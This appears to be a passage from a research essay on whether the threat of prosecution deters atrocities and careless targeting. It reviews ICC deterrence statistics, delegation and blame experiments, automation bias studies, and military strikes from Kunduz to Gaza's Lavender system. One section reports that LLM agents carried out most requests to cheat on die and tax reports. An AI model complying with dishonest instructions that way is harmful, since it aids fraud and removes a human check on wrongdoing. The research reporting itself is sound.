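The best-known comparison is *Can the International Criminal Court Deter Atrocity?* (Jo and Simmons 2016). It followed 101 states that had experienced a civil war since 1945, along with 264 rebel groups, from 1989 to 2011. It used a database built on press reports to count the civilians each government or rebel group intentionally killed each year. It then compared governments that had joined the court with those that had not, allowing for differences such as whether a civil war was under way, how democratic the country was, and how many civilians the rebels were killing.

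They estimated that where a government outside the court would have killed 100 civilians, a similar government inside it would kill about 53. The margin of error is wide, from about 32 to 89. They also estimated the effects of the preliminary examinations, investigations and arrest warrants the court had announced over the previous three years, and of reforms that wrote international crimes into national law.

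| Change | Killed by governments, per 100 otherwise expected | Killed by rebels, per 100 otherwise expected |
|---|---|---|
| The state joins the court | 53 | 171 |
| The court takes one more action a year | 57 | 89 |
| The state strengthens its national law by one step on a four-point scale | 61 | 93 (no clear effect) |

The rebel column uses corrected data. After another researcher found duplicate records, Jo and Simmons (2017) published a correction that cut the rebel observations from 2,196 to 1,396. The effect of the court's activity on rebels shrank and became only marginally significant. Joining the court had seemed to make no difference to rebels, but in the corrected data it was associated with considerably more killing by them, the opposite of what the theory predicts. The results for governments did not change.

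Some governments may join the court because they want it to prosecute rebels they cannot defeat, which could explain the rebel result. The rebels' violence would then be a reason for joining rather than a consequence of it. But the same doubt applies to the result for governments, because how violent a government already meant to be may have affected whether it joined.

The result for the court's activity has a different weakness. Jo and Simmons measured that activity with a worldwide count, so Sudan and Peru have the same figure in any given year. They controlled for time in several ways, but it is hard to separate the effect of the court's activity from the effects of anything else that changed that year.

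Appel (2018), in *In the Shadow of the International Criminal Court*, also found that governments that had joined the court committed fewer human rights abuses. Appel argues that the court harms a government's interests throughout an investigation, long before any verdict. However, Dancy (2024), in *International Punishment, Expression, and Atrocity Prevention*, found no clear effect of joining in data on all countries from 1989 to 2020. Dancy compared each country with itself at other times, which removes the effect of any lasting differences between countries that join and those that don't. Actual investigations, unlike joining, were associated with fewer killings.

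### Fear of trial and fear of disgrace

Jo and Simmons distinguish two ways a court can deter. Prosecutorial deterrence works through fear of trial and punishment. They cite the Colombian paramilitary leader Vicente Castaño, who reportedly gave up fighting partly because he feared the International Criminal Court. Social deterrence works through fear of other people's reactions, such as donors cutting off aid or supporters turning away. A court contributes to it by making clear which acts are unacceptable, even if it never catches anyone.

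Jo and Simmons tested social deterrence by looking at governments that depended on foreign aid and attracted coverage in the *New York Times*, on the theory that donors would notice their crimes. More of this pressure was associated with less killing, but only in states that had joined the court. Each additional human rights organisation was similarly associated with three to six fewer killings a year in member states, and with hardly any change in other states. This result passes only a loose test of statistical significance. Human rights organisations also collect evidence for prosecutors, so their presence raises the fear of trial as well as the fear of disgrace, and Jo and Simmons do not try to separate the two.

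Dancy suggests that courts may also prevent abuses by teaching people what is wrong. Arrests and trials would frighten a calculating commander years before any sentence, so Dancy reasons that if sentences are associated with less killing, the condemnation they express is probably responsible. He finds this association within countries, across regions and worldwide, but the worldwide result is the least convincing. The cumulative totals of trials and punishment can only rise, and they rise together, yet his model links more trials to more killing and more punishment to less. When two series are this similar, opposite results often mean that the model cannot separate their effects.

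### Trials after a change of regime

Most people held accountable for abuses are tried in their own country's courts. Kim and Sikkink, in *Explaining the Deterrence Effect of Human Rights Prosecutions for Transitional Countries* (2010), studied 100 countries that had gone through a political transition, such as the fall of a dictatorship. Countries that prosecuted officials for human rights violations were later less repressive than those that did not, as measured on a scale that covers torture, killings, disappearances and political imprisonment.

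In a later article, *How Do Human Rights Prosecutions Improve Human Rights after Transition?*, Kim and Sikkink (2012) reported that prosecutions were associated with improvement even when they did not end in conviction, and that the link was strongest for torture. Fear of prosecution may also deter abuses in neighbouring countries. According to The Journalist's Resource, which summarised their research, countries that held no trials still seemed to benefit if four or more of their neighbours held them.

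The main difficulty is that a new government can prosecute the old regime's torturers only if it is strong enough to arrest them. A government with that much control over its police can probably also stop them torturing people, whether or not it holds trials. The result for neighbouring countries is harder to explain this way, although reform often spreads through a region along with trials.

These studies mostly concern repression rather than war. Sikkink makes a more modest claim about countries in civil war. According to Scheffer's review of her book *The Justice Cascade*, she found that prosecutions during civil wars "do not make the situation worse". This counters the fear that trials prolong the killing, but it does not show that trials reduce it.

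### What changed fighters' minds in Yugoslavia

In *Deterring Wartime Atrocities*, McAllister (2020) examined which fighters a tribunal can deter. She studied fourteen armed groups in the Yugoslav wars and drew on hundreds of interviews with veterans and witnesses, according to *When Tribunals Deter Atrocities*, a summary of her article. She concluded that deterrence is most likely when the tribunal has enough support to pursue suspects, the armed group depends on backers who care about war crimes, and the group's leaders control their troops.

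On The International Security Podcast's *Deterring Wartime Atrocities and the Yugoslav Tribunal* (2020), McAllister said that the tribunal had not deterred the groups fighting in Croatia, Bosnia or Kosovo. In Croatia and Bosnia, they did not believe it would pursue them. It had no police, and NATO was unwilling to make arrests. Wesley Clark, the American general who commanded NATO's forces in the Kosovo war, recalled on the same programme that the United States had decided against pursuing suspects in Bosnia, partly to avoid provoking more fighting. That policy changed in the summer of 1997. Human Rights Watch's *Yugoslavia's War Crimes Tribunal Showed Promise and Limits of International Justice* (2018) records that all 161 people the tribunal indicted eventually faced justice or died. Most of this came too late to deter abuses in the wars in Croatia and Bosnia, which had ended in 1995.

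The exception was the 2001 conflict in what is now North Macedonia. Tribunal staff arrived early, NATO and others supported them, and McAllister thinks fear of prosecution kept some fighters from committing abuses they wanted to commit.

Interviews like hers can reveal motives that a count of deaths cannot, but veterans have reason to present themselves as having respected the law. North Macedonia was also by far the least violent of these conflicts, and both sides had other reasons to want Western support, so it is hard to say how much of their restraint was due to the tribunal. The failures of deterrence are more informative. Fighting in Kosovo broke out after NATO had begun arresting suspects in Bosnia, and it still involved widespread ethnic cleansing, so a court that can have suspects arrested is evidently not enough to deter abuses.

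### When the other side can retaliate

In wars between states, an army may obey the law because it expects the enemy to do the same. *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (Morrow 2007) compared how well warring states obeyed the law during the twentieth century on subjects from poison gas to the treatment of civilians. Democracies that had ratified a treaty were more likely to obey it, but ratification made no difference to how non-democracies behaved. When both sides had ratified, each side's conduct depended more closely on the other's.

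Average compliance also varied by subject, with the rules on gas near the top and those on civilians near the bottom. This fits the idea of reciprocity, since only a government can order a gas attack, but any soldier can shoot a civilian, and the enemy may not know whether the soldier's superiors approved. Morrow's comparison has the same weakness as the others, because a democracy that ratifies a treaty may already have intended to comply. In his account, ratification is useful partly because it signals that intention to the enemy.

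An enemy who cannot tell whether an autonomous weapon hit a house by accident or on purpose might retaliate for an accident or fail to respond to a crime. Neither response gives an army a reason to be careful.

### How a useless court can appear to work

All these studies are observational, meaning the researchers could not choose which states joined a court or where prosecutors opened cases. Simmons and Danner (2010), in *Credible Commitments and the International Criminal Court*, found two kinds of state especially likely to join: peaceful democracies with little to fear from prosecutors, and states with weak institutions and a history of civil war, which wanted to make a believable promise to change.

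Suppose 50 of 100 governments are already reforming and will each kill 50 civilians, while the other 50 will each kill 100. If 40 of the reformers join the court but only 10 of the others do, members will kill an average of 60 civilians and non-members 90, a third fewer for members even though the court had no effect. Jo and Simmons tried to correct for this by matching member states with comparable non-members, and got similar results. They acknowledge that matching works only for differences researchers can measure, and nobody has a good measure of a government's intentions.

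The timing of investigations can also make them look more effective than they are, because prosecutors go where the violence has been worst. In a hypothetical country, soldiers kill 50 civilians a year for four years and 1,000 in the fifth. The court then opens an investigation, and the killing returns to 50 a year for the next five years, as it would have anyway. The average is 240 a year without an investigation and 50 with one, so the court seems to save 190 lives a year.

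The timing of court action may partly explain Dancy's largest result. He estimates that an investigation by the International Criminal Court is associated with about 370 fewer killings a year, seven times the average for a country in his data. Timing has the opposite effect when a tribunal starts work before the worst violence, as in Yugoslavia, and he finds that the presence of a special tribunal is associated with about 165 more killings a year. He also left out Rwanda in 1994. The UN created its tribunal for Rwanda just after the genocide, so including that year would have made international courts look enormously effective.

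The database also covers only forces that killed at least 25 civilians, and Jo and Simmons counted the rest as zero, so a fall from 30 deaths to 20 can look like a fall from 30 to zero. Forces that fear investigators may hide bodies, keep journalists away or leave the killing to a militia, which would lower their recorded death tolls without saving anyone.

Studies of single countries give mixed results. Dancy describes research on the Democratic Republic of Congo in which atrocities increased around the time of one rebel leader's conviction in 2012 and declined after another surrendered in 2013. In Kenya, joining the court changed little, but killings by state forces fell after the court opened an investigation. Overall, the evidence makes it fairly likely that investigations restrain some governments and some rebels who care about their reputation. The evidence that membership alone restrains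 them is weaker, and the size of either effect is very uncertain.

### Warrants and sanctions since 2020

None of these data sets runs past 2020, and the court has since pursued much more powerful defendants. In 2024 it issued warrants for four senior Russian officials and commanders over missile strikes on Ukraine's power stations. The charges included causing excessive incidental harm to civilians, which is more relevant to military AI than a massacre is. Russia kept attacking the power grid, though it might have attacked more often without the warrants. In November 2024 the court also issued a warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu.

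According to Dancy, Israel's foreign minister confirmed in 2019 that Netanyahu had put off demolishing a Bedouin village because he feared provoking the court's prosecutor. But a leader who already faces arrest may no longer fear provoking an investigation, because he has less to lose.

In February 2025 President Trump authorised sanctions against people working for the court. McAllister's first condition implies that this should weaken deterrence, since prosecutors need governments to provide evidence and make arrests. A month later, Philippine police arrested the former president Rodrigo Duterte and sent him to The Hague, which should have strengthened deterrence among leaders who expect to lose power one day. A researcher would struggle to separate these effects, because the events happened so close together and leaders everywhere heard about both.

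### From deliberate killing to carelessness

Jo and Simmons, and also Dancy, used a database that excludes civilians killed unintentionally, so it would not include the deaths in the fuel-tank case. If a government stopped massacring villagers and began bombing their villages carelessly, the data would show an improvement. These results therefore cannot show that the threat of prosecution makes armies more careful with targeting software.

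Preventing mistakes also requires more of a commander than refraining from a deliberate crime. A commander who fears prosecution for murdering prisoners only has to not give the order, but one who wants to avoid mistakes has to spend time and money on checks, and has to think of doing so before anything has gone wrong.

Some of the findings may still carry over. Kim and Sikkink's result for prosecutions without convictions is the most encouraging, because inquiries into mistaken strikes will rarely end in a conviction. If being investigated is unpleasant enough, officers may check more carefully to avoid it. The effect was also strongest for torture, which often takes place in a state's own buildings under regular supervision. An office that approves targets is more like a police station than a battlefield in that respect, although mistaken strikes, unlike torture, are not deliberate.

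National law also matters more than international law for carelessness, because a state can punish negligence that the International Criminal Court cannot. Jo and Simmons's result for legal reform modestly supports punishing negligence under national law, but the reforms they measured covered international crimes such as genocide, not carelessness such as skipped checks.

McAllister's condition about control over troops may be easier to meet with machines. A general who fears prosecution cannot be sure that every soldier will obey a new order, but he can have technicians set every drone to turn back when it loses its link. Deterrence would then depend on whether he expected anyone to blame him for the setting. Social pressure might also work on him if his government's allies and voters cared as much about accidents as about massacres.

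### Data on AI-assisted strikes

A study of carelessness would have to count strikes and targets, because a country's yearly death toll reflects changes in the fighting as well as changes in care. For each target, researchers would need to know what the software recommended, which version was used, how long an officer looked at the recommendation, how much civilian harm she expected and whether she approved it. They would also need to know who was actually there and whether officers in that unit had reason to expect an inquiry if they were wrong.

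Decision-support software could ease one problem in the older studies, which is that a massacre a commander decided against leaves no record. The software can log every target that an officer rejects. If officers rejected more bad recommendations after an army began investigating mistakes, without also rejecting more good ones, that would be fairly direct evidence of greater care. For autonomous weapons, researchers would have to look at earlier decisions, such as launches that commanders cancelled and designs that procurers refused.

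An army could also produce a fair comparison by introducing a new rule in stages. It could draw lots to decide which half of its targeting units would face automatic inquiries from January and which half from July, and compare the two halves in between. Drawing lots would prevent the more careful units from choosing to go first and skewing the results. If 3% of strikes were wrongful to begin with, detecting a fall to 2% would take about 3,800 strikes in each half. A unit that approved 90 targets a day would reach that number in six weeks, but somebody would have to determine whether each strike was wrongful.

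Exercises would need far fewer cases. Trainers could plant errors among the recommendations and count how many the officers approved. Detecting a fall in the share approved from 50% to 40% would take just under 400 planted errors in each group. Officers may behave differently when they know that no one can die, so exercises could supplement the records of real strikes but not replace them.

Researchers could not rely on the army's own count of its mistakes, because officers who face penalties for errors have a reason to report fewer. The rule would then appear to work even if officers were no more careful. Outside investigators would have to examine a random sample of strikes, including ones nobody had complained about. Researchers would also need to record what units did in place of the strikes they called off, since an officer who rejects a doubtful drone target and orders an artillery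 barrage instead has not necessarily made anyone safer.

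## Experiments on delegation, conduct and blame

Experimenters can randomly choose which participants face a threat of punishment, or which may delegate a decision to a machine. Any later difference between the groups then comes from that treatment or from chance. But participants usually play for small sums or judge made-up scenarios, so little is at stake, and most have never served in the military.

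### Cheating through a machine

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues paid 597 Americans to report ten die rolls. Participants saw each roll on a screen and earned one cent for reporting a one, two cents for a two, and so on. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest person earned 35 cents, while someone who reported ten sixes earned 60. One group reported the rolls themselves, and the other three instructed a simple program to report for them.

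| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| In person | About 95% |
| By writing a rule for each number the die could show | About 75% |
| By choosing example data to train the program | About 50% |
| By setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In a second study, about 600 people could choose between delegating and reporting in person. About half delegated, and they cheated at nearly the same rates as in the first study.

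Pay depended only on the numbers reported, so fear of punishment cannot explain these differences. Köbis and colleagues think that people dislike seeing themselves as cheats, and that a vague instruction lets them avoid this. On this view, a person holds back if the expected penalty plus the discomfort of doing wrong exceeds the gain. Suppose the commander would gain 2 from an unlawful strike, and her expected penalty has fallen to 1 because she can delegate. If ordering the strike outright causes her discomfort of 1.5, the total is 2.5 and she still holds back. If she can turn a dial towards "more targets" and this causes discomfort of only 0.5, the total is 1.5 and she goes ahead.

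The figure for the dial probably exaggerates the effect. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so someone who set it at random would have been honest 14% of the time. But people with the dial or the training data were also more likely to cheat as much as they could, and the main results held when the researchers compared the amounts reported. The result for written rules surprised the researchers, because people who had to spell out the lie still cheated more than people who told it themselves.

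For an army, this is a modest argument for the written directives that Devitt proposed. A commander has to face what she is asking for when she must write "continue over the town without a link", but not when she sets a confidence threshold.

Köbis and colleagues also compared human and machine agents, this time with instructions in ordinary language. In the die task, about a quarter of the 390 people who wrote instructions asked for some cheating, and they did not clearly request more cheating from machines than from humans. In a similar task about declaring income for tax, they asked machines to declare 83% of the income and humans 85%. The agents differed much more in how often they complied. Across the two tasks, human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating, although they earned more by complying. Large language models carried out about 95% of such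 requests in the die task and 60% in the tax task. The most effective remedy was an explicit ban added at the end of the user's instructions.

The four models in the study, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now several generations old, so these rates are a poor guide to those of current models. The difference from human agents still matters for targeting, because a soldier who receives an unlawful order may refuse it or report it. Replacing the soldier with a program removes someone who might have stopped the commander or testified in court. Köbis and colleagues acknowledge that the program may leave better records, but these help only if someone reads them.

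A supplementary study is closer to procurement because participants picked an agent by looking at its past reports. They preferred dishonest agents, and they were more willing to pick a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest person.

Experiments disagree about whether delegating to AI makes people behave worse. In *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, people who involved an AI in deciding how much money to give a stranger gave less. More generous people were more likely to involve the AI, perhaps because they had more guilt to avoid, so the difference is not explained by meaner people choosing to use it. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found the opposite effect in a game where a group loses money unless its members contribute enough to a common fund. Groups cooperated more when each member had an artificial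 agent play for them. A plan fixed in advance may stop people from giving in to temptation or retaliating against someone who let them down. Similarly, a commander may set better limits before a battle than in the middle of it.

### When the victims can punish

*Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) is the most direct test of deterrence among these experiments because it varied the threat of punishment. Students in Zurich played in groups of four. Player A could divide 20 points equally, giving everyone 5, or unfairly, giving 9 each to A and B and 1 each to the other two. A point was worth about $2.40. In some sessions A could leave the choice to B. In some sessions one of the other two players could also give up a point to take up to seven points from the rest of the group.

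| | Fair outcomes | Players A who delegated |
|---|---|---|
| No delegation, no punishment | 35% | Not possible |
| No delegation, punishment | 63% | Not possible |
| Delegation, no punishment | 20% | 17% |
| Delegation, punishment | 61% | 56% |

The threat of punishment worked whether or not A could delegate. When punishment was possible, the option to delegate hardly changed how often the outcome was fair, but it changed who made the choice and who was punished for it. When A chose the unfair split directly, A lost 4.27 points on average. When A delegated and B chose it, B lost 3.96 points on average and A lost 1.31.

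The unfair split gave A 4 points more than the fair one. The penalty for choosing it in person slightly exceeded that gain, as Bentham recommended, but the penalty for delegating did not. After punishment, A earned an average of 5.93 points by delegating, 4.80 by being fair and 4.73 by being unfair in person.

If the victims had taken the full 4.27 points from A after an unfair choice by B, A would have earned about 4.75 by delegating, slightly less than by being fair. But taking the full amount from both A and B would have required more than eight points, and the rules allowed only seven, so Holmstrom's problem of a fixed amount of punishment applies here too.

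In another version, A could leave the choice to a computerised die that picked the unfair split 40% of the time. The die resembles the fuel-tank drone more than player B does, because nobody can punish it and A knows the odds. A lost 2.98 points when the die picked the unfair split, compared with 4.64 when A chose it directly. Using the die therefore reduced A's penalty by about a third, even though no other person had made the choice, and brought it below the benefit of the unfair split.

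Students did not correct this with experience. When they played ten rounds with changing partners, the victims kept sparing those who delegated, and the share of players A who delegated rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five.

Each of the one-round versions had only about 35 players in A's position, so the true effects could be considerably larger or smaller than those measured. The conditions were also far better for deterrence than those in a war. The victims knew at once who had made the choice and could impose the penalty themselves, while the families in the fuel-tank case can do neither. Bartling and Fischbacher show that punishment can restrain people who delegate when detection and attribution are certain, but delegation to an autonomous weapon may prevent that certainty.

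### Punishing honest failures

Player A's choice was selfish, but most accidents with targeting software will be failures by people who meant no harm. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) tested how observers treat such failures. At a German university, 149 participants solved ten logic puzzles, and each then chose whether another participant's bonus would depend on the chooser's own answers or an agent's. For some the agent was another person, and for others it was an algorithm that made as many mistakes as the participants. The participant whose bonus was at stake then raised or cut the decision-maker's pay by up to €4.

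| Whose failure cost the other participant the bonus | Average change in the decision-maker's pay |
|---|---|
| Their own, when they could have used a person | +€0.73 |
| The person they delegated to | +€0.83 |
| Their own, when they could have used an algorithm | +€0.85 |
| The algorithm they delegated to | +€1.30 |

On average, people rewarded even those who failed. They were significantly more generous to those who had relied on the algorithm than to those who had failed by themselves, but relying on another person brought no clear advantage.

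This is weak evidence that machines shield people from blame better than other humans do. The gap was significant for algorithms and insignificant for people, but that does not prove that the two gaps differ. The result for algorithms only just passed the usual test of significance, and it was one of four comparisons. Participants also did not seem to exploit the effect. Slightly more delegated to the algorithm than to a person, 56% against 46%, but chance could easily explain the difference. They mostly delegated when they doubted their own answers, which is a good reason to delegate.

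*Does AI and human advice mitigate punishment for selfish behavior?* (2025) found no such leniency for people who took advice from a machine. Observers held selfish decision-makers more responsible when they had followed an AI's advice than when they had followed a person's, but did not punish them differently. The two findings may be compatible. In Feier and colleagues' experiment the algorithm's answer was the one that counted, much as an autonomous weapon's choice is, whereas someone who takes advice still makes the final decision, like an officer using decision support. But two experiments with different tasks cannot establish that observers distinguish between delegating a decision and taking advice.

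### Following the software

An officer who follows a recommendation can also avoid feeling that they made the decision. The usual worry about decision support is automation bias, or over-trusting a machine. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested for it among 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Respondents had up to ten seconds to say whether a partly or wholly obscured aircraft belonged to their own side or an adversary. In most rounds, a human analyst or an AI algorithm then gave them a recommendation that was randomly right or wrong, and they could change their answer.

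Participants in Horowitz and Kahn's study changed their answers 23% of the time. How often they did so after advice from the AI varied with how much they knew about AI. The estimated rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a little more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about something overrate their understanding of it. If they are right, a short briefing on AI could make officers more credulous. But the study did not assign anyone to learn about AI, so people who knew more may have differed in other ways.

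Changing an answer also does not necessarily show too much trust in a machine, since people who are guessing have good reason to listen to advice. In five practice rounds, with clear pictures and no time limit, respondents identified an average of only 2.65 aircraft correctly, hardly better than guessing. Horowitz and Kahn see no reason to expect soldiers to behave differently from the public in this task, but training is a reason, since soldiers who have practised would need less help.

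Experiments with cadets suggest that it matters how well people think they can see for themselves. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, asked 81 Australian officer cadets to play a gunner protecting colleagues. They watched short films in which a stranger produced a weapon or a harmless object, and decided whether to shoot. Some films had correct or incorrect labels like those recognition software would add, and others had none, but the labels had no significant effect.

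The cadets' own eyes were not always reliable, however. When the stranger wore military clothing and carried an oddly shaped camera instead of a rifle, their estimated chance of deciding correctly fell from 94% to 32%, even in clear footage. They shot the person with the camera about two times in three, and labels made no measurable difference. They also remained confident when they were wrong.

The study could easily have missed an effect of the labels, because only 27 cadets watched the blurred footage, where labels should matter most. In one set of films, their estimated chance of a correct decision was 87% with a wrong label and 70% with no label, and even that gap was not statistically significant.

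Horowitz and Kahn's results suggest how to reconcile the two studies. Their respondents changed their answers more often in the harder rounds, and less often if they had done well in the practice exercise. The cadets trusted what they saw and ignored the labels. An officer with 20 seconds per target and no other source of information is probably more like the members of the public guessing at aircraft than like the cadets.

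Advice can shift moral judgements as well as identifications. In Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues' *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), 62 American cadets spent three months working with an adviser in command exercises. The adviser was a humanoid robot for 41 of them and a person for the other 21. The cadets then chose among five ways of dividing deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. Sacrificing all the civilians led to about 4 million deaths in total, and sacrificing all the soldiers to about 6 million.

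When the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 20 of the 41 cadets advised by a robot changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 advised by a person. The adviser then recommended protecting civilians, and 28 of those 30 changed again. Just over half of the 30 ended with their original answer. The robot was about as persuasive as the human, but neither seems to have changed many convictions. Some cadets may also have changed their answer simply because they were asked again, since the experiment had no control group without advice. An officer's choice between soldiers and civilians may depend on which recommendation came last, which is worrying for a court.

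Following orders can weaken the feeling of having acted. In *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain*, Caspar and colleagues (2016) had volunteers earn money by pressing a key that gave another person a painful electric shock or took some of that person's money. Sometimes the volunteers chose freely, and sometimes an experimenter ordered them to do it. People tend to perceive less time between an action and its result when they act voluntarily. The volunteers perceived a longer gap under orders than when they chose the same harm, and their brains responded less to the result.

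People's sense of time is only an indirect measure of how responsible they feel. A recommendation from software is not an order, but an officer whose commander expects 100 approvals a day may experience it as one. If she felt less responsible as a result, she might be less careful, though she would still be just as responsible for what she approved.

### Whom observers blame

Outsiders' opinions matter for deterrence because officers and politicians fear disgrace as well as trial. In 2019 Malle and colleagues published three surveys in which a human drone pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI had to decide whether to strike a terrorist compound, which would put a child at risk. More than 80% of the respondents willing to judge the machines morally said the strike should go ahead, whoever was deciding. According to the summary in *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in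 human-autonomy teaming*, they blamed the human pilot far more for cancelling the strike than for launching it, but blamed the machines about equally for either choice.

Malle and colleagues suggest that people see a pilot as part of a chain of command, so launching seems justified and cancelling looks like disobedience. If so, public blame could push human pilots towards attacking in doubtful cases. This view of pilots would also help explain why an officer might fear overruling software that her superiors have endorsed, but the story does not test that directly because nobody in it overrules a machine.

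Kneer and Christen (2024) based a survey on Sparrow's scenario of an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who want to surrender. Respondents in the United States, Japan and Germany were quite willing to hold the system itself morally responsible, and they partly excused the humans who worked with it. They also had strong retributive inclinations, which supports Danaher's prediction that people will want to punish someone. But some of their blame went to a machine that cannot suffer a penalty, and deterrence weakens when blame shifts from the commander to the machine.

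The wider research is inconsistent. In one study described in the first of these sources, people held an autonomous car less responsible than a human driver for an equally serious crash. In another, people judged the automated crash more harshly and wanted more compensation for the victims. *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* also reports no settled conclusion on how people judge decisions by AI. These judgments may depend on whether a story describes a selfish act, an accident or a dilemma, and on whom else the respondent can blame.

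Opinion polls about autonomous weapons are easier to interpret, but their results depend on how the question is asked. An Ipsos poll published in 2021 for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots found that 61% of adults in 28 countries opposed the weapons, and more than half of those opponents said the weapons would be unaccountable. Horowitz showed in 2016 that Americans became much more willing to use autonomous weapons when told that this would protect American troops. A government that expects voters to punish it for a drone's mistake should therefore also expect them to be much more forgiving if the drone saved soldiers.

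Participants' judgments about a hypothetical strike are a poor predictor of real verdicts. Participants spend a few minutes on the scenario, know exactly what happened and have no ties to anyone involved. After a real strike, the facts may be in dispute for months, and the people deciding whether to charge an officer may be that officer's superiors.

### Whether having to answer makes people check

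The most useful experiments for understanding carelessness among officers are older ones about aircraft. In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) had participants perform simulated flight tasks with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Automation bias can lead people to miss a problem because the aid did not flag it, or to follow a wrong instruction even though other instruments contradict it. Participants who had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions showed less of this bias than those who did not.

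This is close to what Bovens meant by anticipation, and it required only the expectation of having to explain oneself, not a heavy penalty. It also suggests that the forum should ask about the conduct it wants to encourage. If commanders question officers only about how many targets they process, the officers have little reason to check the software more carefully.

In contrast, when Mosier and colleagues tested professional pilots in flight simulators in 1998, making them more accountable did not significantly improve their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation were more likely to check it against other instruments, and they made fewer errors.

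The pilots already answered to airlines and regulators, so an experimenter's demand may have added little to the accountability they felt. Conscientious pilots may also be more likely both to check and to say that they feel accountable, in which case the feeling does not cause the checking. Serving officers are more like the pilots than like laboratory volunteers. If they already expect an inquiry after a bad strike, reminding them that they are accountable may change nothing. If they have learned from experience that nobody will investigate, an army would probably have to hold some inquiries before the threat of one made them check.

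## What followed actual strikes and accidents

Officers learn what to expect partly from what happened to other officers. A colonel checking a long list of targets may never have read a treaty, but she probably knows whether anyone lost a command over the last strike on a hospital or school. Seven episodes since 2003 give some idea of what she would have learned. In most of them, armed forces killed people they had not meant to kill, and in some, software chose or recommended the target.

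### Three mistakes from before the current software

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that can track, classify and shoot down missiles and aircraft with little human help. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen.

On 23 March a Patriot near the Kuwaiti border classified a returning British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The operators had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The British defence ministry's inquiry, published in summary the following year, found that the software's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad, that the Tornado's identification transponder was not working, and that the Patriot crew had trained to react quickly but not to spot false alarms.

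On 2 April another battery shot down an American F/A-18 after the system displayed a missile that did not exist. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, explains in *Army of None* that the crew had left the system in automatic mode with its launchers on standby. When a superior told them to bring the launchers to ready, the system fired without an order.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriots had operated largely automatically and that the army had taught operators to trust them. It recommended more human control. It counted about 41,000 allied flights during the campaign and only nine Iraqi missile attacks. If a system mistook just one flight in 1,000 for a missile, it would raise 41 false alarms for nine real ones, so an operator who trusted every alarm would be wrong about four times out of five. Neither government announced a prosecution.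 Investigators later worked out why the Patriot's software had misread the Tornado, although the crew could not have done so in that minute.

On 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship fired at a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for about half an hour and killed 42 people. The crew were looking for a building that the Taliban had seized. After they moved off to avoid a suspected missile, their targeting system pointed to an empty field, so they searched by eye and settled on the hospital. When the aircraft returned to its original position, the system pointed to the correct building, but the crew stuck with the hospital, which matched the description they had heard. The crew read the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters before firing, but nobody there noticed that it was on the military's no-strike list.

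The US military investigated its own strike on the hospital and published a redacted report of some 3,000 pages about seven months later. It disciplined 16 people, including a general, with measures from counselling to suspension, and paid families $6,000 for each death. Nobody faced a criminal charge, because the investigators found that those involved had not known the building was a hospital. Médecins Sans Frontières asked for an independent international commission to investigate, but the United States did not agree.

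In Kabul in August 2021, analysts followed a white Toyota for about eight hours and mistook its driver, an aid worker named Zemari Ahmadi, for an Islamic State bomber. The Pentagon admitted its mistake 19 days after the strike, after *The New York Times* had reconstructed his day and shown that he had been loading containers of water. The air force's inspector general blamed confirmation bias and poor communication, and noted that the video showed a child at the site two minutes before the launch. The Pentagon promised the family money and help to leave Afghanistan. As Chomanski stressed, it punished nobody, and it released much of the underlying evidence only in 2023, after the newspaper sued for it.

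The Kabul strike changed policy. In August 2022 the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, issued a plan that put specialists in civilian harm into the military's regional commands and created a centre to study past mistakes. Austin's successor, Pete Hegseth, had cut much of this by the time the United States attacked Iran.

Sixteen people faced discipline for the strike on the hospital, and nobody did for the strike on the Toyota. Software chose neither target, so armies were already inconsistent about accountability before AI could have been a cause.

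### Israel's targeting software in Gaza

The public has two contradictory accounts of the Israeli army's use of a system called Lavender in Gaza. One comes from interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, published in April 2024 by the magazine *+972* and the Hebrew site Local Call. The other comes from the army's statements to those two publications and *The Guardian*.

| | The officers | The army |
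|---|---|---|
| What Lavender is | An AI system that marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants | A database for cross-checking intelligence, not a list of people to attack |
| Human check | Often about 20 seconds, mainly to confirm that the target was a man | An analyst has to examine each target independently |
| Errors | About 10% in a sample the army checked | No figure |
| Civilian deaths accepted | Up to 15 or 20 for a junior militant, early in the war | A separate judgement for each strike |

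The army and the officers may disagree less than it seems, because the army was describing its rules and the officers were describing what they did. A rule can require an independent examination even when officers have only 20 seconds to do it.

The army also claims that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict who is one. This is harder to accept, because in early 2023 an Israeli colonel responsible for data science in military intelligence publicly described software that started from known members of an armed group and searched for people who resembled them. The colonel added that humans made the final decisions. The army has been more open about a second system, the Gospel, which recommends buildings and other structures as targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in 2023 that the army used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the machine now produced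 100 a day.

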